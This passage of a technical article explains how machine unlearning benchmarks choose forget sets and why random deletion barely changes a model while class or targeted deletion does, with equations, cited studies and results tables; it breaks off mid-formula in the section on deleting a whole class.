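# Random and targeted deletion in machine unlearning benchmarks

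## How a machine unlearning benchmark works

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain examples. It is needed because deleting the training files leaves traces of the data in the model. *Making AI Forget You* (Ginart, Guan and colleagues, 2019) reproduces an email notifying researchers that some participants in UK Biobank, which holds genetic and medical records from half a million people, had withdrawn and no longer wanted their data used. Researchers had trained thousands of classifiers on those records. Deleting a row from a database takes a moment, but retraining a large model without that row can take weeks.

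Many unlearning methods are faster than retraining the model, and researchers compare them on benchmarks. Every benchmark needs a set of examples to forget, and many benchmarks pick them at random. People who ask for erasure want specific data removed, such as a patient's own records, a publisher's book, or a batch of wrong labels that an engineer wants to get rid of. How much this difference matters depends on what the benchmark measures.

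### Classifiers, loss and decision boundaries

A classifier is a model that assigns one of several labels to an input. As an invented example, a collection of 1,000 photos has fifty photos of each of twenty people. Each photo is labeled "child", "adult" or "senior" according to the person's age. Five of the people are children, so 250 photos are labeled "child". A classifier for this collection computes a probability for each label and assigns the photo the most probable one. If each photo is a point in a space, the decision boundary is the surface where the two most probable labels tie, such as the surface between photos classified as "child" and those classified as "adult".

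The loss is a number for how wrong the predictions are. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label: about 0.11 if that probability was 0.9, and about 2.3 if it was 0.1. Training lowers the average loss in many small steps, each of which adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters. Mahadevan and Mathioudakis (2021), in *Certifiable Machine Unlearning for Linear Models*, write out the whole objective for logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers:

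$$L(\mathbf{w},D)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i\in D}\ell(\mathbf{w}^{T}\mathbf{x}_i,y_i)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert^2$$

Here $\mathbf{x}_i$ holds the features of example $i$, $y_i$ is its label, $\mathbf{w}$ holds the parameters and $\ell$ is the cross-entropy. The last term keeps the parameters small. With two labels, the decision boundary is the flat surface where $\mathbf{w}^{T}\mathbf{x}=0$. Each example contributes one term to an average, and all the terms together determine every parameter. Removing a photo therefore means dropping its term and finding the new minimum, since erasing any single parameter would not remove it.

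### Exact and approximate unlearning

The forget set, $D_f$, contains the training examples that the model has to unlearn, and the retain set, $D_r$, contains the rest. The retrained reference is a model trained from scratch on the retain set alone. Unlearning succeeds to the degree that the unlearned model matches this reference.

Matching needs a careful definition, because training involves chance. It starts from random parameters and takes the data in random order, so two runs on the same photos end in slightly different models. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, therefore compare distributions, meaning the spread of models that a procedure yields over many runs. If $A$ is the training procedure and $U$ the unlearning procedure, exact unlearning requires that

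$$U(A(D),D,D_f)\quad\text{and}\quad A(D_r)$$

have the same distribution. Retraining satisfies this trivially. Bourtoule and colleagues found a cheaper way, which they call SISA: split the data into shards, train a separate model on each, let the models vote, and retrain only the model whose shard held the deleted example.

Approximate unlearning requires only that the two distributions be close. Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *Are we making progress in unlearning?*, their analysis of a 2023 competition with nearly 1,200 teams, use a definition that borrows from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much a computation reveals about any one record. For every set $R$ of possible models,

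$$\Pr[A(D_r)\in R]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[U(A(D),D,D_f)\in R]+\delta,$$

and the same must hold with the two procedures swapped. Setting $\varepsilon=\delta=0$ gives exact unlearning. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0$, no outcome can be more than about 10.5% likelier under one procedure than under the other.

*Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (2019) showed that such a guarantee can be proved for linear classifiers. For most methods that work on deep neural networks, nobody knows $\varepsilon$ in advance, so researchers have to estimate closeness with an experiment, called a benchmark.

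Some authors use "unlearning" more loosely, for any training that stops a language model from disclosing something. *Position* (2026) argues for reserving the word for cases with a precisely specified forget set and an explicit retraining reference, or a stated proxy for one. The choice of forget set is a well-posed question only in this stricter sense.

### A benchmark run, step by step

Cianfarani and Cohen (2026), in *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning*, describe the common procedure, which comes to five steps.

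1. Researchers train the original model on the full training set.
2. They apply a deletion rule, the procedure by which the benchmark chooses the forget set. Everything else becomes the retain set.
3. They run each unlearning method on the original model.
4. They train the retrained reference from scratch on the retain set, with the same training recipe.
5. They compare each unlearned model with the reference.

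Two further comparisons help interpret the results. The first is the do-nothing baseline, which is the original model scored as if it had been through unlearning. A method that scores no better than this has had no effect the benchmark can detect. The second is the noise floor, the difference between two models trained on the same data with different random seeds (the numbers that fix the chance elements of a run). Nobody can expect a method to get closer to the reference than a second retraining would.

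The choice of random seed can change the results a great deal. In *SUPREME*, Andreou, Lanyon and colleagues (2026) repeated the whole procedure with ten seeds on 17,534 face photos of 105 celebrities. When they deleted a random 0.1% of the training photos from a small image network, one method's accuracy on the forgotten photos fell short of the reference by 49 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 34. Part of that spread arises because 0.1% of the collection is at most 18 photos, so each one shifts the accuracy by more than five points. Even so, anyone who ran a single seed could have reported a gap far from that average.

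### The methods under test

A handful of methods recur in these comparisons:

- **Fine-tuning** continues training on the retain set alone, in the expectation that the model's fit to the forgotten examples will fade.
- **Gradient ascent** runs training backwards on the forget set, so that each step raises the loss there.
- **Random relabelling** gives the forgotten examples random labels and trains the model on those.
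- **SCRUB** treats the original model as a teacher and trains a copy to agree with it on the retain set and disagree with it on the forget set.
- **NPO** (negative preference optimisation), a method for language models, treats the forgotten text as an answer to avoid and pushes less hard as that text becomes less probable.
- **SimNPO** is a simpler variant of NPO that does without the comparison to the original model.

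NPO and SimNPO address a known weakness of gradient ascent. Wu and Lim (2026) note in *DecisionUnlearn-Bench* that directly maximising the loss on the forget set is unstable. The loss has no upper limit, so the objective has no built-in stopping point.

### What researchers measure

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Model Sparsity Can Simplify Machine Unlearning*, set out five measurements that many later papers share. The first three are accuracy on the forget set, on the retain set, and on test data not used in training. Jia and colleagues report forget-set accuracy as an error rate, which they call "unlearning accuracy". The fourth measurement comes from a membership inference attack, which uses a model's outputs to predict whether an example was in its training data. Models tend to be more confident on examples they trained on, so a simple attack checks for unusually high confidence.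 The fifth is running time. In their tests on an image classifier, fine-tuning took about 6% as long as full retraining, and gradient ascent took about 2%.

Membership inference is the least settled of the five. The authors of *The Right to be Forgotten in Pruning* (2025) had planned to use it and gave up. By adding or removing a few examples from the sets that calibrate the attack, they could move four of its five indicators to any value between 0 and 1. Triantafillou and colleagues took a more expensive route. They trained many original models and many retrained references with different seeds, ran the unlearning method on each original, and then checked, for each forgotten example, how well an attacker could tell the two groups of models apart. The attacker's false positive rate (FPR) and false negative rate (FNR) give an estimate of $\varepsilon$:

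$$\hat\varepsilon=\max\left\{\log\frac{1-\delta-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{FNR}},\ \log\frac{1-\delta-\mathrm{FNR}}{\mathrm{FPR}}\right\}$$

With $\delta=0$, an attacker who guesses by coin toss has both error rates at 0.5, and the estimate is 0. An attacker who is wrong 10% of the time in each direction gives $\log 9$, or about 2.2. The competition tried many attacks per example and kept the strongest, because a weak attack can fail even when the unlearning is poor. It converted these estimates into a forgetting score, then multiplied that score by the ratio of the unlearned model's accuracy to the reference model's, once for retained data and once for test data. Methods also had to finish in roughly a fifth of the retraining time.

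Wu and Lim measure something more direct: the distance between the probabilities that two models assign to the same inputs. This yields a quantity that matters for any deletion rule, the deletion displacement $D_0$, which is the distance between the original model and the retrained reference. It is the change that unlearning has to reproduce. They then express a method's progress as

$$P=1-\frac{\text{distance from unlearned model to reference}}{D_0}.$$

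The do-nothing baseline scores 0, a perfect match to the reference scores 1, and a method scores below 0 if it moves the model away from the reference. If $D_0$ is close to zero, the ratio becomes erratic, and Wu and Lim do not treat such ratios as stable effects.

### Why low accuracy on the forget set is the wrong target

A classifier that never trained on a particular photo of a child can usually still recognise a child in it, so getting a photo wrong is not the right test of whether a model has forgotten it. In *Do Influence-Derived Data Perturbations Enable Machine Unlearning?*, Wu, Kambimbi and colleagues (2026) prove that when a forget set is drawn at random, the retrained reference's expected accuracy on it equals that model's accuracy on the population the test data come from. This is because the retrained reference never trained on the forget set, so those examples are fresh draws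 from the same population.

One experiment shows how far a method can go wrong by optimizing for low accuracy. Researchers deleted 5,000 random images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, and compared several methods with retraining.

| Model | Forget accuracy (%) | Retain accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) | Membership score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 94.75 | 100.00 | 94.35 | 12.62 |
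| Fine-tuning | 99.74 | 99.84 | 93.82 | 2.53 |
| Gradient ascent | 20.02 | 20.35 | 20.39 | 36.96 |

Gradient ascent has by far the lowest accuracy on the forgotten images, but it gets there by damaging the whole classifier, which now mislabels four in five images, whether forgotten, retained or new. Fine-tuning forgets too little. Its accuracy on the forgotten images is five points above the retrained model's, so it still fits them better than it would if it had never trained on them. The two methods' membership scores also fall on opposite sides of the retrained model's score. Jia and colleagues judge all their measurements only by the gap to retraining, so a higher value is not necessarily better.

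Even when a whole category is removed, zero accuracy on the removed data is not always the right target. Wu and Lim trained language models to sort bank customers' messages into 77 named types of request, then removed every training message of four types. For one of those models, the reference retrained without those messages still classified between 21% and 32% of them correctly. That figure fell to zero when meaningless codes replaced the names of the types, so the model had been using the names to classify the messages. A benchmark that rewarded zero accuracy when the types had their original names would have penalised a model that matched the retrained reference perfectly.

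### Four deletion rules

Most forget sets follow one of four rules, and in the photo collection each could remove fifty photos.

**Random deletion** samples the forget set uniformly from the training set. On average, a forget set of 50 photos drawn this way contains two or three from each person, and 12 or 13 of the 250 labelled "child".

**Class deletion** removes all, or a chosen share, of the examples with one label. Full deletion removes all 250 "child" photos, while partial deletion might remove 50.

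**Correlated deletion** removes examples that share a source or features. For example, it could remove all fifty photos of one woman, or all photos of people who wear glasses. The label "adult" stays in the dataset after the woman's photos are removed, because photos of other adults remain.

**Label-correction deletion** removes examples because their labels or contents are wrong. Suppose an upload error labeled fifty photos of adults as "child". Someone who asks to remove them wants the classifier to stop repeating the mistake, and may not care about privacy.

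Removing one person's photos can be a different type of deletion in different benchmarks, depending on what the model predicts. In the dataset that Andreou and colleagues used, the label is the person's name, so removing one celebrity is a class deletion. In the 2023 competition, the model predicts age from a face, so removing one user's photos is a correlated deletion. The model can still learn about that user's age group from other users' photos.

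The rule also determines what researchers can test. After a class deletion, they can test the model on new photos from that class to see whether the forgetting extends beyond the deleted photos. A random forget set has no matching set of new photos, so Andreou and colleagues use the forgotten training photos themselves. As a substitute, Wu and Lim use the unseen examples whose nearest neighbour in the training data belongs to the forget set.

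### How random deletion became a default

Early research on unlearning was mostly about speed. Ginart and colleagues timed their algorithms, which group data points into clusters, on a stream of 1,000 deletion requests "selected uniformly at random". They assumed that each user's request concerned a single data point. They wanted to delete data quickly without making the clusters worse, and they reported that cluster quality stayed virtually unchanged throughout.

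Bourtoule and colleagues had another reason to spread deletion requests evenly, since this was the worst case for retraining time. Their system saves time when the deleted examples sit together in a few shards, but it must retrain many shards when the examples are scattered. They also studied uneven requests, where a company could save even more time.

Later researchers studied a different question, whether a model still carries the influence of the deleted data, but many kept deleting examples at random. Convenience was probably part of the reason, since random deletion works on any dataset, at any size, without information about who or what the examples show. Jia and colleagues named class-wise and random forgetting as the two main scenarios in 2023, and *Signal-Guided Optimization for Machine Unlearning* (2026) lists the same two. Some comparisons include more than these two. *Statistical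 Roughness-Informed Machine Unlearning* (2026), for example, adds an "adversarial" forget set, selected with a ranking rule to be as hard as possible.

Cianfarani and Cohen object that real deletion requests will depend on people's wishes, circumstances and social circles, and on the data itself. Mahadevan and Mathioudakis raised a more technical objection in 2021. They found that deleting data uniformly at random barely changed the accuracy of their retrained models, even when half the data was removed, and concluded that such deletions offer little insight into how well an unlearning method works.

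## Why deleting random points barely moves the decision boundary

A random forget set has about the same mix of labels as the training set, and about the same proportion of easy, hard and odd examples. The retain set is therefore a slightly smaller sample of the same population, and a model retrained on it usually has nearly the same decision boundary.

The reason random deletion barely moves the decision boundary depends on the model. Some classifiers depend on only a few points next to the boundary, and a random deletion usually misses them. In others, every point affects the parameters, but the effects of randomly chosen points mostly cancel out. For large networks that fit all their training data, the change depends mostly on whether similar examples remain after the deletion.

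### A few points fix the boundary

The simplest classifier has one feature and one threshold, and it labels everything above the threshold positive. Suppose 1,000 training points are spaced 0.001 apart between 0 and 1, and the 500 below 0.5 are negative. The learner puts the threshold at 0.5, midway between the largest negative point and the smallest positive point, so the other 998 points have no effect on it.

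Now delete 100 points at random. Each of the two points next to the threshold has a 10% chance of being among them. If one of them goes, the next point out takes its place, 0.001 further away, and the threshold shifts by half that distance. About 82% of random deletions leave the threshold exactly where it was, and the average shift over all of them is about 0.0001. For a deleted share $q$ and a spacing $s$, the average shift is approximately

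$$\frac{s\,q}{1-q^2}.$$

The shift in the decision boundary grows slowly as more points are deleted at random. Deleting half the points moves the threshold by about 0.0007 on average, and deleting 90% of them moves it by about 0.005.

Deleting the 100 smallest positives leaves the smallest remaining positive 0.1 further to the right, so the threshold moves by 0.05, about 500 times the average shift from deleting 100 random points. If new inputs are spread evenly over the interval, 5% of them change label, compared with 0.01% after the average random deletion.

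The even spacing matters because it guarantees that a replacement is always close by. Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026), in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, analyse the same midpoint rule without that guarantee. They ask what an unlearning method can achieve with only the trained model and the forget set. The threshold does not depend on the points behind the two that determine it, so two training sets can produce the same threshold and then, after the same deletion, very different ones. For whole-number inputs from $-c$ to $c$, they construct a pair whose retrained thresholds lie $c-\tfrac12$ apart, nearly half the range. Deleting a boundary point with a wide gap behind it can therefore move the threshold a long way, but a random deletion removes that point with probability only $q$.

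The same reasoning extends to many features through the support vector machine. In its "hard-margin" form, this classifier picks the shortest parameter vector $\mathbf{w}$ that satisfies

$$y_i\,\mathbf{w}^{T}\mathbf{x}_i\ge 1$$

for every training example, with labels $y_i$ of $+1$ or $-1$. The examples for which the two sides are equal lie closest to the boundary, and they are called support vectors. Deleting any other example leaves the solution unchanged. With $d$ features, $d$ support vectors at most are enough to fix $\mathbf{w}$. So if a dataset has ten features and 10,000 examples, a random deletion of 100 examples misses all ten of those points about 90% of the time, and the boundary then does not move at all.

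In the remaining cases, there is no general limit on the damage. Radić and colleagues construct two training sets that produce the same support vector machine. Removing one example that both sets share and retraining gives two boundaries whose directions differ by at least 90 degrees. But they designed these datasets as a worst case. In a dense dataset, the next point back from the boundary is usually close to the deleted one.

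### The pulls of random points cancel

Logistic regression has no idle points like these, since every example has some pull on the parameters. The gradient of an example's loss, $\nabla\ell_i$, measures that pull. It is the direction in which the loss on that example rises fastest, and its length is the rate of the rise. Training stops at the minimum, where the pulls balance:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla\ell_i(\mathbf{w})=0.$$

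(Each $\ell_i$ here includes the penalty on large parameters, so that the average of the $\ell_i$ is the whole training objective.)

Deleting a set $S$ of $m$ examples upsets the balance. Because the total was zero, the gradients of the retained examples now sum to minus the gradients of the deleted ones. Newton's method estimates the way to the new minimum by dividing the slope by the curvature, which gives

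$$\mathbf{w}_r-\mathbf{w}\approx\frac{1}{n-m}\,H^{-1}\sum_{i\in S}\nabla\ell_i(\mathbf{w}).$$

Here $\mathbf{w}_r$ holds the parameters of the retrained reference, and $H$ is the average Hessian on the retain set, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. The parameters move in a direction that tends to raise the loss on the deleted examples, as expected when the model no longer has to fit them. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) note in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* that this estimate is exact when the loss is quadratic in the parameters.

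The size of the move depends on whether the deleted gradients point the same way. Let $\sigma^2$ be the average squared length of the $n$ gradients. Under random deletion, each example falls in $S$ with probability $m/n$, and each pair of examples does so with probability $m(m-1)/(n(n-1))$. Since all the gradients sum to zero, the dot products between different examples sum to $-n\sigma^2$. The expected squared length of the deleted sum is therefore

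$$\mathbb{E}\Big\lVert\sum_{i\in S}\nabla\ell_i\Big\rVert^2=m\sigma^2-\frac{m(m-1)}{n-1}\sigma^2=m\sigma^2\,\frac{n-m}{n-1}\approx m\Big(1-\frac{m}{n}\Big)\sigma^2.$$

Taking the square root, and leaving the curvature aside, a random deletion moves the parameters by a distance of order

$$\frac{\sigma\sqrt{m(1-m/n)}}{n-m}.$$

Now suppose that the deleted examples have something in common, so that their gradients have a mean $g$ well away from zero. Their sum is $mg$, and the parameters move by about

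$$\frac{m\,|g|}{n-m}.$$

The random sum grows with the square root of $m$, while the shared sum grows with $m$. If we delete 5,000 of 50,000 training examples and the shared pull is weak, with $|g|=0.1\sigma$, random deletion moves the parameters by about $0.0015\sigma$ and group deletion moves them by about $0.011\sigma$, 7.5 times as far.

That advantage disappears for small forget sets. The ratio of the two distances is

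$$\frac{|g|}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{m}{1-m/n}},$$

which falls to 1 at about 100 examples if $|g|$ is still $0.1\sigma$. Fifty random examples already have a mean gradient of about $0.14\sigma$ by chance. One person's fifty photos would have to pull together more strongly than that to move the parameters further than fifty random photos. Correlated deletion is therefore not automatically a harder test than random deletion. It depends on the size of the group and on how much its members have in common.

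For logistic regression on $d$ independent, normally distributed features, Rubinstein and Hopkins find that the gradients of $m$ random examples sum to at most about $\sqrt{md}$ in length, ignoring logarithmic factors. For the worst possible choice of $m$ examples, the corresponding bound is $\sqrt{md}+m$. The extra term dominates only when $m$ exceeds $d$, so in this setting an adversary who deletes fewer examples than there are features has little more effect than random deletion.

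There is also a statistical way to see why random deletion matters so little. The distance for random deletion equals

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt n}\sqrt{\frac{m}{n-m}},$$

and $\sigma/\sqrt n$ is the model's sampling error, again leaving the curvature aside. This is roughly how far the original model already lies from the one that unlimited data would give. Deleting a random tenth of the data moves the parameters by a third of that error. Deleting half moves them by about the error itself, and deleting 90% moves them by three times as much. Because the boundary is the surface where $\mathbf{w}^{T}\mathbf{x}=0$, a small change in $\mathbf{w}$ relabels only those inputs whose score was already close to zero.

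### Four ways to delete data from a linear model

Mahadevan and Mathioudakis tested the effect in 2021, using logistic regression on six datasets. Before trying any unlearning method, they retrained models after deletions of various kinds, to separate the effect of losing the data from the flaws of a method. They chose each example to delete in two steps:

1. They picked a class. In "uniform" deletion every class was equally likely each time, and in "targeted" deletion it was always the same class.
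2. They picked an example from that class. In "random" deletion any example would do, and in "informed" deletion they took the one expected to reduce accuracy the most.

Finding the most harmful example exactly would have meant retraining for every candidate, so the experiments used outliers instead, meaning examples with unusually long feature vectors. Combining the two steps gives four deletion rules. One of them, uniform-random, is the same as ordinary random deletion when the classes are equal in size.

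Uniform-informed deletion of up to about half the data harmed test accuracy as little as random deletion did. Under both rules, accuracy fell only after more than 90% of the data was deleted. Mahadevan and Mathioudakis attribute this to redundancy, since a few examples from each class are enough to separate the classes about as well as possible. Outliers did matter somewhat, as accuracy was lower under uniform-informed than uniform-random deletion and fell much more steeply past the 90% mark.

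Targeted deletion had a different effect from random deletion. The table gives the share of the whole training set that targeted-informed deletion had to remove before the retrained model's test accuracy dropped by 1%, 5% and 10%.

| Task | 1% drop | 5% drop | 10% drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 3s and 8s (MNIST) | 20% | 30% | 37.5% |
| All ten handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1% | 5% | 7.5% |
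| Forest types from map data (covtype) | 5% | 10% | 15% |
| Simulated particle collisions (higgs) | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Photos of cats and ships (CIFAR-10) | 5% | 12.5% | 20% |
| Competition dataset with two classes (epsilon) | 10% | 20% | 25% |

In every row, a 10% drop came well before half the data was deleted. The ten-digit task looks especially fragile because one digit makes up only about a tenth of that dataset, so deleting 7.5% of the data removes roughly three quarters of that digit's examples. Targeted deletion of random examples also caused large drops, but more slowly. For these linear models, deleting examples from a single class did more harm than deleting unusual examples from all classes. Mahadevan and Mathioudakis attribute this to the classes becoming unbalanced, which makes the model worse at recognising the depleted one.

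These results have some limits. Each deletion rule had only two random runs. On the particle data, the size of the drop depended heavily on which class was the target, possibly because examples with missing values mostly belonged to one of the two classes. Accuracy can also stay level while some predictions change from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. The gradient calculation partly addresses this problem because it also gives a small shift in the parameters themselves. Both the accuracy results and the gradient calculation are for linear models.

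### Where the gradient estimate fails

The Newton estimate uses the curvature at the old minimum, so it is most reliable when the new minimum is close by and less reliable for large deletions. Rubinstein and Hopkins prove their results for deletions and feature counts far below $\sqrt n$, which is about 224 when $n$ is 50,000. The worked example with 5,000 deletions is well outside that range, so its figures are only rough guides. Rubinstein and Hopkins conjecture that for random deletions the same pattern continues up to some fixed fraction of the dataset.

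The estimated effect of a deletion also depends on which data is used to compute the curvature. The influence function, a common shortcut, uses the curvature of the full training set and often underestimates the effect. Suppose only one group of patients in a medical dataset had a certain blood marker. Their records both influence the marker's parameter and constrain how far it can move. Once those records are deleted, almost nothing in the remaining data constrains the parameter, so it can move much further than predicted from the full-data curvature. Even for random deletions, Rubinstein and Hopkins found that the Newton step was substantially closer to full retraining than the influence function was, both on synthetic data and on a classifier of film reviews. The difference was greatest for larger deletions.

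Deep networks raise a more basic problem because their loss is non-convex, with many separate minima. Two training runs on the same data can end in different minima, with very different parameters but similar predictions. Rubinstein and Hopkins's theorem guarantees, under certain conditions, that some local minimum lies near the Newton step. But retraining from a new random start may well end in a different minimum, so for deep networks, comparing outputs makes more sense than comparing parameters.

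The estimate is least informative when a network fits every training example almost perfectly. If the network gives each correct label a probability close to 1, each gradient is close to zero, so the gradients of any forget set sum to nearly zero, whether the examples are random or closely related. The curvature of the cross-entropy loss is also close to zero, so the formula divides one near-zero number by another. Yet a network retrained without those examples does get some of them wrong. To find out which ones, researchers have to measure how much each prediction depends on having that example in the training set.

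### Similar examples remain

That dependence is weak when the training set contains many similar examples. We can think of the data as a collection of subpopulations, each a small group of nearly interchangeable examples, such as side-on photos of older men in hats. The model can still learn how to label the rest of a group from a few remaining members, and loses that ability only if the whole group is deleted.

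Random deletion rarely removes a whole group. If it takes a share $q$ of the data, a subpopulation with $k$ examples vanishes with a probability of about $q^k$, because each of the $k$ examples has to go. (The approximation works when $k$ is small compared with the number of deleted examples.) For a random deletion of 10% of the data:

| Examples in the subpopulation | Chance that all of them go | Expected losses among 1,000 such groups |
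|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 100 |
| 2 | 1% | 10 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1 |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.01 |

A request that specifies the group removes all of it, whatever its size. Cianfarani and Cohen represent this in a simplified model of learning in which the error rises only when a whole subpopulation is deleted. In that model, finding the most harmful deletions within a fixed limit is a version of the knapsack problem, which involves choosing the most valuable set of items that fits in a bag of limited size.

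The same idea can save work. Li, Ye and Hu (2025), in *FUNU*, describe a recommender system with two users, Amy and Bob, who want their data removed. Ten other users have shopping records like Amy's, and nobody has records like Bob's. Removing Amy's data would change the system much less than removing Bob's, so they call removals like Amy's "unnecessary unlearning". Their method skips any requested example that has enough close neighbours of the same class in the retain set.

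In tests on three image collections, with random forget sets of 30, 50 or 100 images, on average only about 44% of those images still needed unlearning by the paper's criterion. When the requests instead covered half of one class, that share rose because many of each image's neighbours were being deleted too.

Li and colleagues then tested the effect of skipping the other images by training models that still included them. On CIFAR-10, such a model classified 79.9% of all the requested images correctly, compared with 79.6% for the retrained reference. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, the figures were 55.4% and 44.3%. This 11-point gap suggests that many of the skipped CIFAR-100 images were not redundant. Having similar neighbours is therefore a useful but fallible guide to whether deleting an image will matter, and it seems to work less well when each class has few examples.

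Redundancy also affects what unlearning should aim for. *Rethinking Federated Unlearning via the Lens of Memorization* (2026) argues that unlearning should erase the memorised information in a deleted example rather than everything the example contains, because the remaining examples may support some of the same information. Memorised information tends to sit in rare and thinly covered parts of the data.

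### Memorised examples are the exception

The $q^k$ argument has an exception when a subpopulation has only one example, because deleting it leaves no copy to replace it. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argued that such cases matter because natural data is long-tailed, meaning that rare subpopulations together make up a sizeable share of it. In his mathematical model, a learner has to memorise the labels of rare examples to come close to the best possible accuracy. It also has to memorise outliers and wrong labels, because it cannot tell them apart from useful rare examples.

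Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on real networks. They measured the memorisation of an example as the change in the chance of getting it right when it joins the training set:

$$\mathrm{mem}(i)=\Pr[\text{correct on } i \text{ after training on } D]-\Pr[\text{correct on } i \text{ after training on } D\setminus\{i\}].$$

A score near 0 means the other examples are enough for the network to get the label right, while a score near 1 means it gets the label right only because it trained on that example. Measuring this directly would have taken millions of training runs, so Feldman and Zhang instead trained thousands of networks, each on a random 70% of the data, and compared the networks that had seen a given example with those that had not.

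On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos, about 32% of the training examples had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing all of them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of random examples lowered it by about 2.6 points. The difference is smaller than one might expect, probably because the memorised examples include outliers and mislabelled photos whose removal doesn't hurt accuracy.

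In a second, more selective experiment, Feldman and Zhang searched CIFAR-100 for pairs in which one memorised training image strongly affected the network's accuracy on one test image. They found 1,015 pairs, involving 888 test images. They then removed all the training images in those pairs, at most 2% of the training set, and retrained 100 times. Overall test accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. On the 888 test images it fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, which accounts for nearly all of the overall loss. Most of these test images depended on a single training image, as the theory predicts for rare subpopulations.

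This experiment shows that a small, well-chosen deletion can have a large effect, but Feldman and Zhang chose the training images for their effect on particular test images, so a large drop in accuracy on those test images was to be expected. CIFAR-100 also contains many near-duplicates, and the strongest pairs were almost always duplicates or photos from the same series. Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do we train on test data?*, found that 10% of CIFAR-100's test images have a duplicate in the training set, as do 3.3% of CIFAR-10's. A network can classify these images correctly by memorising the training copy, so its accuracy on them is weak evidence of how it would handle new photos.

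Later work supports a weaker version of the original finding. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports that discouraging networks from memorising did less harm on a version of CIFAR-100 without the duplicates, so duplicates explain at least part of the apparent benefit of memorisation. They do not seem to explain all of it, because more than 80% of the influences that Feldman and Zhang found were below the level typical of duplicates, and most of those were between similar-looking photos from different series.

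The pattern also holds for networks that learn to represent images without labels. In *Memorization in Self-Supervised Learning Improves Downstream Generalization* (2024), removing the most memorised images from the training data reduced accuracy on later tasks more than removing random images did, across several image collections.

Whether a model memorises an example also depends on the rest of the data. If an example has only one close neighbour, deleting that neighbour may leave it the only one of its kind. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) describes a related "privacy onion effect", in which removing the outliers most vulnerable to privacy attacks exposes examples that were previously safe. A list of memorised examples made before a deletion may therefore be out of date afterwards.

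A random forget set contains memorised examples only in proportion to their share of the data. In the earlier CIFAR-10 comparison, the model retrained without the deleted images still classified about 95% of them correctly. A network that fits its training data classifies nearly all of them correctly, so unlearning needs to change the predicted label for only about one deleted image in twenty. For the rest, the do-nothing baseline already predicts the same label as the retrained model, though this alone does not settle whether random deletion can still test privacy.

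### Deep networks do lose some accuracy

The flat accuracy curves that Mahadevan and Mathioudakis found for linear models do not carry over fully to deep networks. Feldman and Zhang's CIFAR-100 networks reached 75.9% test accuracy when trained on the full dataset, while the 4,000 networks trained on a random 70% of it averaged 72.3%. Randomly deleting 30% of the data therefore lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, whereas the linear models lost almost no accuracy when 50% was deleted. A CIFAR-10 network also loses some accuracy under random deletion.

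CIFAR-100 is a demanding case because each of its classes has only a tenth as many images as a CIFAR-10 class, but it still contains some redundancy. *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning* (2018) ranks training images by how often a network goes from classifying them correctly to getting them wrong during training. Removing some CIFAR-100 images in order of that ranking did not affect accuracy on new images. Random deletion ignores the ranking, so it also removes some images that matter for accuracy.

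Another of Feldman and Zhang's experiments helps explain why deep networks differ from linear models. They took a network trained on all of CIFAR-100, kept its internal representation of each image fixed, and retrained only the final linear layer on random 70% subsets. Test accuracy stayed at 75.8%, practically the same as with all the data. Only 38 training images had a memorisation score above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when the whole network was retrained. The final layer behaved much like the linear models of 2021, and most of the memorisation took place in the earlier layers. The fixed representation still came from all the images, including the supposedly deleted ones, so this was not a true deletion. An unlearning method that adjusts only the last layer would likewise leave the deleted images' influence on the representation in place.

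The loss from random deletion is nevertheless small for the amount of data removed. Removing a random 30% of CIFAR-100, or 15,000 images, led to a loss of 3.6 points. Removing the influential images, of which there were at most 1,015, led to a loss of 2.5 points, or about ten times as much per image.

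## Deleting a whole class

Deleting random examples changes the model little because similar examples remain in the training set. Deleting a whole class removes most of those similar examples too, since a photo's closest neighbours usually share its label. The retrained reference model then behaves very differently from the original.

### Where the deleted images go

A classifier gives each label $j$ a score $z_j$ and converts the scores into probabilities $p_j$. For an example whose correct label is $y$, the slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to each score is

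$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_j}=p_j-\mathbf{1}[j=y],$$

where the last term is 1 for the correct label and 0 for every other. Training moves the scores against the slope, so each example pushes the correct label's score up and all the other scores down. If the retain set has no automobiles, every example pushes the "automobile" score down and none pushes it up. A network trained from scratch on such data learns never to predict that label, so its accuracy on the deleted class is zero.

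A network retrained without the automobile class still has to give a photo of a car some label. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Wang and Sundaram (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Forgetting*, retrained a CIFAR-10 network without automobiles and found that it mostly labelled them as trucks. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Debiasing Machine Unlearning with Counterfactual Examples*, retrained a CIFAR-100 network without rabbits, and it labelled 37% of them as hamsters, 26% as mice and 19% as squirrels. To match the retrained network, an unlearned model therefore needs the same probabilities on the remaining labels as well as zero accuracy on the deleted class.

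An obvious guess is to set the deleted label's probability to zero and scale up the rest in proportion:

$$q_j=\frac{p_j}{1-p_f}\quad\text{for } j\ne f,$$

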